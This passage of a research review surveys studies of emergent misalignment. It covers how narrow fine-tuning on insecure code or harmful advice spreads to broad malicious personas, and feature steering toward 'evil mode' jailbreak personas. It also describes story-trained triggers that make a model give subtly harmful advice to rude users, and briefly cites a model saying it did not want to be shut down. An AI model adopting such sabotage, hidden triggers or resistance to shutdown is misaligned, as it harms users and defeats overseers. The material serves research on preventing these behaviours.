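The sum runs over all the other words, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In Elhage's account, the sum is mostly noise. When words are correlated, the sum can carry useful information. For example, the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely.

For example, suppose that |*w*|² is 0.5 for "Christmas", that its inner products with "December" and "snow" are both 0.4, and that the constant is −0.4. A passage with all three words gives an output of 0.9 for "Christmas". "Christmas" alone gives only 0.1, so the network relies on context to recognise it. "December" alone gives 0, but "December" and "snow" together give 0.4, as if "Christmas" were partly there. Prieto and colleagues saw something like this with "Beatles", which the network hardly recovered in isolation. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles",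 the other words improved its reconstruction.

This makes the two explanations look much more like one, because the overlap between directions stores how well one word predicts another in the text and also produces the spillover. This may also explain why an ordinary model doesn't become hostile when it reads insecure code, since a neighbouring feature becomes active only when several signals point to it.

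Related words clustered most clearly when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Weight decay favors relying on the correlations because that takes a total squared weight of only about *m*, the number of dimensions, while keeping *d* features apart and filtering out the noise takes about *d*. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, relying on the correlations takes about a tenth as much. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so the result may carry over to those models.

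The same paper shows that geometry can also arise without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The cities still formed a map inside the network, because coordinates are useful for the task. Two traits could similarly end up close together because the model uses them in the same computation, regardless of whether the text attributes both to the same people. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, recommends interpreting an observed arrangement alongside the training objective and the data.

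This is also hard to apply to traits, because these networks respond to what occurs in the same passage, whereas the text-correlation explanation is about which traits occur in the same character. If a novel describes a kind nurse and a cruel doctor on every page, counting what occurs in each passage would associate kindness with cruelty, but a model of characters would treat them as opposed.

There is little evidence from actual language models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that sparse autoencoder features that occur together also lie near each other, far more than they would if the geometry were random. This result describes large groups of features, so it doesn't show whether two particular traits overlap because of the text. It is also unclear which causes which. If two feature directions overlap, activity along one can set off the detector for the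 other, making the features seem to occur together more than the underlying concepts do.

The most important pair here is insecure code and toxic language. Minegishi and colleagues state that the two often occur together in real text, and they consider it plausible that the directions are close for this reason. For example, they say people in informal forums often use heated language when discussing bad practices such as overly permissive file permissions. They do not appear to have measured this co-occurrence. It could be measured in an open corpus by comparing how often abuse appears near insecure code and near similar secure code. What to count as insecure code would be worth checking, because automatic descriptions of their insecure-code features mention file paths, user permissions and data handling, which are hardly insecure in themselves.

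The similarities between insecure code and toxic text are also highest in the early layers, which tend to track the wording of the text more closely than later layers do. That would fit a link between the kinds of vocabulary they use better than a link between the kinds of people who write them.

### When trait directions form

If fine-tuning uses features from pretraining, those features must exist before any assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for them in 17 checkpoints of Olmo-3 7B, a model with publicly released intermediate versions. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, had the model continue the description, and compared its activations for opposite versions of Alex. They did this for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

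Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors could be extracted only once the model wrote coherent text, so the directions may have formed earlier. At the earliest usable checkpoint, a trait's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its final version. Adding early vectors to the finished Instruct model still brought out the traits, though vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not remove it.

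The results were similar for Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes at 1.4% of pretraining, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. This exception is important because evil is the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can draw on trait directions formed in pretraining, but weaker evidence that correlations between traits in the text determined how those directions relate. The evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel over pretraining, and the researchers suggest that the two may be intertwined. They leave open which data formed the vectors. A next step would be to compare the similarity between each pair of trait vectors at each checkpoint with how often characters in the training text combine those traits.

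Having the directions is apparently not enough to make traits move together. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned a series of Olmo-3 pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the effect changed sign repeatedly during pretraining. The pretraining data was in random order, so the correlations in it stayed roughly constant. Neither those correlations nor a stable evil direction can by itself explain why the effect reversed.

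Something else must connect insecure code to the wider trait. Wen and colleagues suspect that the representations behind such generalisation break and recover as different circuits compete for limited capacity. In another test that fits this idea, they gave the models 90 to 102 ordinary facts about a historical figure, such as Hitler, written as if that person were answering questions. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, Olmo-3 32B correctly named the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of the person's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A model may therefore recognise a character at one checkpoint but fail to use that character to connect other facts, which is closer to separate associations than to one shared representation. Which of the three readings is correct could depend on the checkpoint.

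### The Assistant axis

The Assistant's traits matter most in practice, and a base model has not yet learned to be the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant's origins by having three open models answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from a reviewer to a leviathan. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

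In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants, with the Assistant at the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant axis* as the Assistant's average activations minus the characters' average activations. In Qwen 3 32B, transparent, grounded and flexible traits were associated with the Assistant's end of the axis, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic traits were associated with the other end.

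Gemma 2 27B has a base version and an assistant version. Running the assistant's answers through both versions produced nearly identical main directions. This suggests that the directions came from pretraining. However, both models were reading text the assistant had written, so the results could match because the models process text similarly, even if the base model never used these directions in its own writing.

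Steering is a better test. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the axis added, the completions more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant, and as friendly, kind or helpful, and less often as having a religious purpose. Gemma's completions also described a less extraverted and less neurotic speaker, and Llama's a less open one.

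One direction therefore moved several traits at once in models that had never been trained as assistants, and the combination resembles a recognisable kind of person, as the causal chain predicts. Agreement between models also supports the chain. The characters' positions on the main direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, although different companies had trained them. Similar text could produce this agreement, but accidents in how each model packs its features are unlikely to. The agreement was weaker for less important directions, and Gemma's third direction was almost unrelated to those of Qwen and Llama. So the text may determine the broadest groupings of traits, while the finer ones depend on the model.

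However, the axis doesn't measure how good or evil a character is. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful characters available, but emergent misalignment also requires something to select one.

Marks and colleagues caution that all evidence of this kind may be biased. Features that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers will mostly find the pretrained features and overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from pretraining.

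### Web pages that activate misalignment features

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the link from misaligned models back to text, and then from text to models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. After this training, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. Versions trained on good advice about the same subjects showed almost no misalignment.

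The team used sparse autoencoders to find which features differed between the two versions. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant had become less active. The team then picked 25 to 39 promising features per model, added each one's direction to a model trained on good advice, and tested whether it produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to at most 10%. About a fifth of the features produced misaligned answers within that limit.

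| Model | Highest misalignment from steering one feature | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.58% | 22.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.25% | 24.58% |

The feature that produced the 62% figure responds to attempts to talk a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Each steering figure is the best result across many features and steering strengths, so the comparison favors steering. But randomly chosen features almost never worked. In the three smaller models, their best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features.

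Some features also reversed misalignment. Strengthening a Llama feature for claims to be an assistant cut the misalignment rate after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 22.92% to 1.67%. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to undo it across subjects. A feature that can produce misalignment isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning produces it. If these models have shared features for bad character, they have several, because the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment in answer to the same question: dreams of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

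Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top-ranked documents included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of abuse and coercive control, and vigilante stories that present harm as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any topic. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active for 21 of the 23 features.

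If these documents contain the correlations behind the features, one might expect training on them to cause misalignment. The team tested this for three features. They had a language model write a user's request to fit each document and kept the 1,000 most suitable pairs. In one version, the answer was the human-written document with web clutter removed. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new request and answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate. The last column excludes incoherent answers from the total.

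| Model | Answers in the training data | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Human-written | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human-written | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the synthetic pairs reliably cause emergent misalignment, unlike the human-written documents. Their effect also carried over between models. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training on synthetic pairs made from documents that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature. In Gemma 3, synthetic pairs made from random documents had a weaker effect (3.96% compared with 10.42%), so the documents' content matters as well as the question-and-answer form.

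The failure of the human-written text is less clear than the raw rates suggest, because much of the difference comes from incoherence. A model that mostly rambles has few chances to give a coherent misaligned answer. Among coherent answers, the two versions are about level in Gemma 2, and the gap in Gemma 3 is smaller than in the raw rates. However, some of the misaligned answers may be a by-product of damage to the model, since randomly chosen human-written documents also produced a little misalignment and a lot of incoherence. At the lowest learning rate, Gemma 3 trained on 1,000 pairs gave six misaligned answers out of 240 (2.50%) when the pairs had human-written answers and five out of 240 (2.08%) when they had synthetic ones.

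The documents were also odd replies for an assistant to give. Someone who answers a request with a fan page about a villain is most likely a fan, so under the persona selection model, such training should not produce much malice. A victim's account of abuse is even weaker evidence of malice. Text like this could teach a base model which traits occur together in villains without suggesting that the Assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, in which fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role and synthetic pairs do this efficiently.

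Vetter's experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic question-and-answer pairs worked because of their format or because a language model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues' downvoted chemistry answers suggest the format was responsible, since people wrote them in reply to real questions and they still caused misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on human-written answers to Vetter's questions would test this directly.

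Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about where the features came from. Fine-tuning on 1,000 documents can show whether they activate a persona in a finished model, but the causal claim is about what the model learned from millions of documents during pretraining. The documents that activate a feature most strongly may not be the ones that created it, and these came from a substitute corpus because the models' own pretraining data is not public. Vetter and colleagues say that the direct test would be to remove or add such documents during pretraining, which they did not have the resources to do.

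## What happens when the training text is changed

Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to change the text used in pretraining, but other researchers have changed what models learn from.

Suppose 10% of the characters in a corpus are liars, and 60% of the liars are cruel. Adding more liars of the same kind makes lying more common, but 60% of liars are still cruel. The text-correlation explanation therefore predicts that a model trained to lie will end up about as cruel as it would have without the addition. That prediction changes only if the 60% changes. Changing how common a trait is takes less planning, and the largest experiment on training text changed only how common a trait was.

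### More text about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether writing about AI affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material in a stage called *midtraining*. One model got ordinary text. For another, the team used a blocklist to replace most writing about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other text. Two more models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

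The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction. In each, an AI faced a choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself, and the document explained why the AI chose one option over the other. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

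| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. Each question had two options, presented in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became less decided rather than more malicious. But adding the bad documents only near the end of training raised the rate further, which indecision wouldn't explain.

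The team then trained all four models to be assistants, using the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from good examples still chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had learned from bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

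These documents changed how often AI characters behave well. They tied good conduct to being an AI, but they weren't designed to change which traits occur together in a character. Personality tests on the base models give some idea of what else changed. Models trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than models trained on ordinary text or bad examples. Scores for the five broad traits, such as openness and extraversion, hardly differed between models. According to one caption, the model with the lowest scores on the dark traits was trained on filtered text and documents about *misaligned* AI. Unless "misaligned" is a mistake for "aligned", these scores don't simply follow the conduct that the text describes.

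Tice and colleagues also report that their method did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The text-correlation explanation can account for this. Going from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold. Suppose the prior odds of a malicious Assistant fell by the same factor. In the earlier worked example, one insecure answer multiplied the odds of a malicious character over an ethical one by 60, more than enough to cancel that reduction. Even if each example carried only a thousandth of that weight in log odds, about 500 of Betley's 6,000 examples would cancel it. More text about good AI lowers the prior, but insecure code is still evidence of the same kind of person. To weaken that link, the corpus would need many people who leave security holes in others' programs but are otherwise kind. However, the negative result gives the text-correlation explanation little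 support, because the explanation can accommodate it so easily.

In a separate test, the team added fiction during midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The fiction reduced misalignment far less than the documents about high-stakes choices did. Another set of stories featured a virtuous being with an invented label. When told that it was that being, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. But the team had also removed other writing about AI from this model's training text, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

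### An artificial language without characters

Real text is hard to change in one respect at a time. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of text, such as court opinions or old novels, and gave each version a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 items. The average neuroticism score fell from 3.14 to 2.75 after the novels, and conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 3.46 after biomedical papers and Wikipedia. If the items divide evenly among five traits, each average has a standard error of about 0.09, so the rise in conscientiousness could be chance. They also claim a causal link between personality and features of the text, such as the frequency of commands. But the mixtures differ in subject, style and vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate one cause, and it didn't control which traits occurred together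 in the text.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, got tighter control by inventing a language. It has 64 units, called "steps", and each can be written as several different strings of tokens, much as one idea can be worded in different ways. Each prompt has a task label and a chain of three to six steps. Each task has two valid answers. In one task, for example, they are the last step of the chain and the first. The researchers arbitrarily call one answer aligned and the other misaligned.

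Researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 network on both aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give only aligned ones. Next, they trained it briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of task and domain. Each domain is a set of steps with its own rules about which step can follow which. Four versions of the network differed only in the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100%.

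When the narrow training used the easiest task, choosing the first or last step, 15% to 18% of answers elsewhere were misaligned regardless of the share. With the hardest task, listing every step in the chain that belongs to one of two hidden groups, the rate elsewhere rose from about 7% at the lowest share to about 15% at the highest. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the trained task, so better learning of that task doesn't fully explain the increase. Askin and colleagues think that, for a hard task, pretraining must include the misaligned answer for a network to build representations that carry it from one domain to another.

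These results concern how common the misaligned answers were. Each pretraining example showed an answer chosen at random, so one answer gave no information about the next. Unlike Andreas's invented encyclopedia, the corpus has no authors with consistent habits, so a model could not learn from it that an author who gives the misaligned answer to one task gives it to others.

Misaligned answers still spread between tasks in another experiment with the same language. Training on the first-or-last task in a single domain raised misaligned answers to that task by an average of 37 percentage points across domains. They also rose by 41 points on a task about the most or least frequent step and by 34 on one about the ends or middle of the chain, but by at most 5 on tasks with a different structure. The misaligned answers seem to have spread through shared computation, not through correlations in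 the pretraining text.

The narrow training flipped only similar tasks from aligned to misaligned answers. A supporter of text correlations could argue that the fine-tuning stage in between had tied the tasks together by showing aligned answers to all of them. But if that stage had taught the network a general switch between aligned and misaligned answers, the narrow training should have flipped every task.

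In a smaller version of the language, adding a single direction to the activations of an aligned network cut its share of aligned answers across all tasks and domains from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the same direction from a misaligned network raised aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. So one direction can influence behaviour across many tasks even when the training data contains no people.

The testbed only loosely resembles characters in text, because choosing the first step over the last isn't a disposition and neither answer harms anyone. Askin and colleagues say that it doesn't model the content of harmful answers, and that the effect of pretraining shares in natural language is still an open question. The testbed does reproduce one pattern they found in real models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, for example, misalignment spread more readily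 to advice on other subjects than to other kinds of request, such as summaries.

### Stories about people

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic stories about people and then tested the Assistant in ordinary chats. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one that is 500 to 1,000 words long. No story in the main experiments mentions an AI.

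The first experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for help with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In most, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the rest, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. When 100 of the 6,000 stories were of this second kind, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

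The test conversations covered topics absent from the stories, such as a circuit breaker that keeps tripping, so the model hadn't just memorised advice. Using 2,000 sabotage stories raised the rate further. The open model Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern, though it gave some harmful advice to rude users even before fine-tuning, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice. This experiment, too, varied how common a behaviour was, while every sabotage story tied the behaviour to an insult in the same way.

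A second experiment tested preferences. The researchers wrote dialogues in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets or comforts someone in distress, then added narration that hinted at the helper's feelings. In one story, the helper's fingers rest on the spreadsheet like a pianist's on the keys, while in another they pause when the task is mentioned. The researchers removed any story that stated a preference outright. Each set of 4,000 stories hinted at a preference for spreadsheets, a preference for emotional support, or neither.

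| Stories used to train Kimi-K2.6 | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| No hint | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column shows trait entanglement, since the stories contain nothing about puzzles. When the model learned to like spreadsheets, it also came to like logic, presumably because pretraining had already linked the two and the stories left that link unchanged. Dislike of spreadsheets carried over to logic much less.

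### Bees and crows

To change a link between traits, the researchers wrote 8,000 stories with two types of helper, one polite and useful, the other dismissive. When someone tells them not to do something, polite helpers start talking about bees and dismissive helpers about crows. A second dataset swaps the two habits. Half the stories about each type never trigger the habit, so they show only the helper's manner.

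After this training, Kimi-K2.6 showed the polite helpers' habit in about 50% of ordinary chats where a user told it not to do something, and the dismissive helpers' habit in about 10%. *Story Imprinting* calls this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smaller when the other characters were polite people asking for help, with the Assistant showing their habit about 20% of the time and the helpers' habit 30%.

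Because the habits are arbitrary, this is a direct test of whether text can link behaviours. Politeness and bees have no obvious connection, unlike malice and insecure code, and swapping the habits cancels out any connection they do have. Both habits are equally common in both datasets, so if the Assistant's favourite topic changes with the swap, the pairing must be responsible.

When instructed to be dismissive, the same models showed the dismissive helpers' habit more often than the other habit, so they had evidently learned both habits and which manner went with each. In another test, one type of helper was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As instructions gave the model more of these features, that helper's habit generally became more frequent and the ordinary helper's less frequent. The affinity effect also appeared in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, when example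 dialogues set a polite or dismissive tone, so it doesn't depend on assistant training.

This result differs from trait entanglement as defined earlier in two ways. Mentioning bees on cue is much narrower than a trait like honesty, and the researchers changed the model's manner with an instruction, whereas entanglement concerns the effects of training. A small follow-up experiment would address the second difference. Researchers could take a model that has learned from these stories, fine-tune it on dismissive replies to users who never tell it not to do something, and then check whether it talks about crows more often when users do tell it not to do something.

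### Elite universities

Polite and dismissive helpers may differ in ways the researchers didn't intend, such as how much they talk. To avoid this, the next experiment used stories written with a blank for a university's name, for instance on a helper's cup or sweatshirt, which the researchers filled in at the end. Some helpers got an elite university such as Stanford or MIT, and others got one such as the University of Northern Iowa. When someone said they were confused, helpers from one group compared things to otters and those from the other group to octopuses, and another version again swapped the two habits. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite group's habit 49.6% of the time and the other group's 21.7%.

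The same method worked for moral views. In each of 6,000 stories, a character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. The researchers associated the elite universities with one side, with the other, or with both at random.

| Stories used to train GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Chose a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
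| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 25.2% | 16.3% |

Reversing the link moved the results by 34 points on the open questions and 27 on the charities. But training on the stories with random universities moved the charity result by 53 points, so comparing only the first and last rows would credit the link with a change it mostly didn't cause. The link's effect on the open questions comes mainly from the stories where elite characters favour the future, while its effect on the charities comes mainly from those where they favour the present.

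It is unclear why the Assistant would resemble graduates of elite universities, since nobody trained it to claim a degree. The resemblance may be incidental, because the Assistant is a technical expert on many subjects, or representing the Assistant as such a graduate may have helped the model during assistant training. The model might instead give more weight to prestigious sources. *Story Imprinting* cites a study by Slocum and colleagues in which a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe, but that study used documents about a single factual claim.

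This experiment comes closer than the others to manipulating a correlation. It has versions with a positive, a zero and a negative correlation, and the arguments are equally common in all three. However, attending a university isn't a disposition, and nobody trained the model to become more or less like an elite graduate. The result relies on the Assistant already resembling one.

### A problem for persona selection?

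*Story Imprinting* may conflict with the persona selection model. Third-person stories about humans aren't direct evidence about who the Assistant is, just as a novel about a murderer isn't evidence that the novelist kills people. Pretraining text also presumably contains no familiar character who gives good advice but changes the subject to bees when told not to do something, so fine-tuning couldn't produce such a character if it only selected among existing ones.

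The Bayesian version updates the probability of each character type, P(*c*), but holds fixed how that type behaves, P(*y* | *x*, *c*). The stories seem to change that behavior. After training on them, the model predicts that polite helpers will mention bees, and the Assistant, as a polite helper, mentions them too.

A supporter of persona selection could accept this, since pretraining consists of learning how different characters behave. Marks and colleagues already count the Pangolin experiment, which also changed how a character behaves, as evidence for the theory. But if fine-tuning can change both who the Assistant is and how that kind of character behaves, the theory can explain almost any result unless it has some way to predict which change will happen.

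The researchers prefer to describe the effect in terms of internal states. Let *L*(story) be the model's state just after a character is told not to do something, and *L*(chat) its state after a user tells the Assistant the same. Training teaches the model to mention bees after *L*(story), and the habit appears in chat to the extent that *L*(chat) resembles *L*(story). A polite conversation beforehand makes the two more alike. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans, so whether the character is human seems to matter little.

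This nearly combines the two main explanations. The text determines which habit goes with which kind of helper, and similarity between internal states determines who else acquires it. But the experiments measured only behaviour, so the similarity is inferred. Confirming it would require comparing activations in the stories and the chats.

The effect of stories in real pretraining, where other text vastly outnumbers them, is also uncertain. Simple triggered habits still appeared when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. In the base model, though, the stories had a much weaker effect when mixed with text resembling pretraining data. Some evidence from real pretraining comes from a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, which estimated how much individual documents influenced particular answers. For a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down, one of the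 most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

Developers also add documents during midtraining to give the Assistant a chosen character. For instance, Chloe Li and others trained models in 2026 on synthetic documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. According to *Story Imprinting*, such work doesn't directly study which characters influence the Assistant most, so it provides little evidence about which traits the text links.

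### Characters with correlated traits

None of these experiments varies how often characters in the pretraining text have both of two traits and then fine-tunes the model on one of them. That would be the most direct test of the text-correlation explanation. Researchers could choose two traits, A and B, that ordinary text hardly connects, perhaps thrift and a dry sense of humour, and write three sets of documents about invented people. In every set, half the people would have A and half would have B, but the proportion with both would differ from set to set.

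| Link between A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | People with A who also have B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Negative | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Researchers could pretrain a matched model on each set, along with the same ordinary text, and give all three the same assistant training, using examples that reveal neither trait. They could then fine-tune each model on examples that show A and contain no information about B. If the model treats the Assistant as one of these people, the Assistant starts with a 50% chance of having B. Once the examples have established A, that chance should rise to 80% in the first model, stay at 50% in the second and fall to 20% in the third. Real effects would probably be smaller, but their order and signs matter more than their size.

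If traits move together because of accidents in how a network packs its features, the change in B shouldn't depend on the set of documents. It might still differ between training runs, so each set would need several runs. If text correlations create shared features, the change in B should depend on the set, and the model's internal directions for A and B should be most similar in the first model and least similar in the third.

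A few precautions would make the result easier to interpret. Each document should show only one of a person's two traits. Otherwise the model might learn only that words occur near each other, as Prieto and colleagues' small networks did. The invented people should resemble the Assistant, since the affinity effect suggests that the Assistant would pick up little from people unlike it. Filling in blanks in a shared template, as with the university names, would keep the documents otherwise identical.

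The main obstacle is computing time. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so three sets of documents with three runs each would take about 180,000 hours. They also found a method that takes less computing. Adding half a billion synthetic tokens about good AI at the very end of training, alongside as many ordinary ones, left 15.2% of choices misaligned after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when such documents had been present throughout. But trait directions appeared very early in Olmo-3's pretraining, so adding documents at the end would show whether text can relink traits that a model already represents, not how the original links formed.

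Training on a small artificial corpus would take even less compute. The language of Askin and colleagues already covers the case with no link. Dividing the text among authors, each with a consistent preference on every task, would add positive and negative links. The network would then have to infer the author from a few answers, as Andreas's small network did.

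## What happens when the shared direction is blocked

Researchers can also intervene on the model rather than the training text. If traits move together because they share a direction, a model whose activations can't move along that direction should still be able to learn the trained trait, but its other traits should not change.

### During training or after it

Steering or ablating a model after fine-tuning shows only whether its misbehaviour now depends on the direction. For example, fine-tuning might increase lying and threats through separate features, which a later layer then combines into a direction for hostile text. Ablating that direction would stop both behaviours, even though the direction did not link them during training. Conversely, training could spread a trait through a shared direction and then build other routes to the same behaviour. Ablation would leave those routes intact,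 so researchers could miss the direction's role in training.

Blocking the shared direction during training tests whether the model learns through it, because any learning must then happen without it. Researchers also need to block random directions for comparison and check that the model still learned the trained trait, since a block that stops all learning would also keep other traits from changing.

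Nadaf tested removing the same set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during and after training. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned cut its misaligned answers by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing them throughout training cut the rate from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made almost no difference at either time. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found that ablation after training partly worked, reducing misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. So a direction can matter more for acquiring misalignment than for expressing it afterwards, though Nadaf acknowledges that ablating a finished model may be a weaker operation.

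### One direction from many datasets

Blocking a single shared direction assumes that different kinds of bad training data misalign a model through the same one. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that they largely do. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using only nine rank-1 adapters. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, and a rank-1 adapter computes a single number from the activations and adds a fixed direction scaled by that number. Six of the nine contributed to general misalignment, while two specialised in the subject of the training data. The team also extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and used it to remove misalignment from models trained with larger adapters and on other datasets.

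*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) describes a similar convergence in the parameters. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed them in similar directions, and interpolating between two of the fine-tuned models produced models that were still harmful. If the tasks had led to unrelated solutions, the interpolated models might well have lost the harmful behavior.

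Some of this similarity could come from fine-tuning in general. To check, Nadaf removed the activation shift common to three misaligned models and compared what was left. The remaining shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But the three models were fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme sports advice, which have much the same format.

Li and colleagues compared directions from datasets that look less alike. The table gives average cosine similarities across layers.

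| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

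The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers before ablation. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%. Ablating the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

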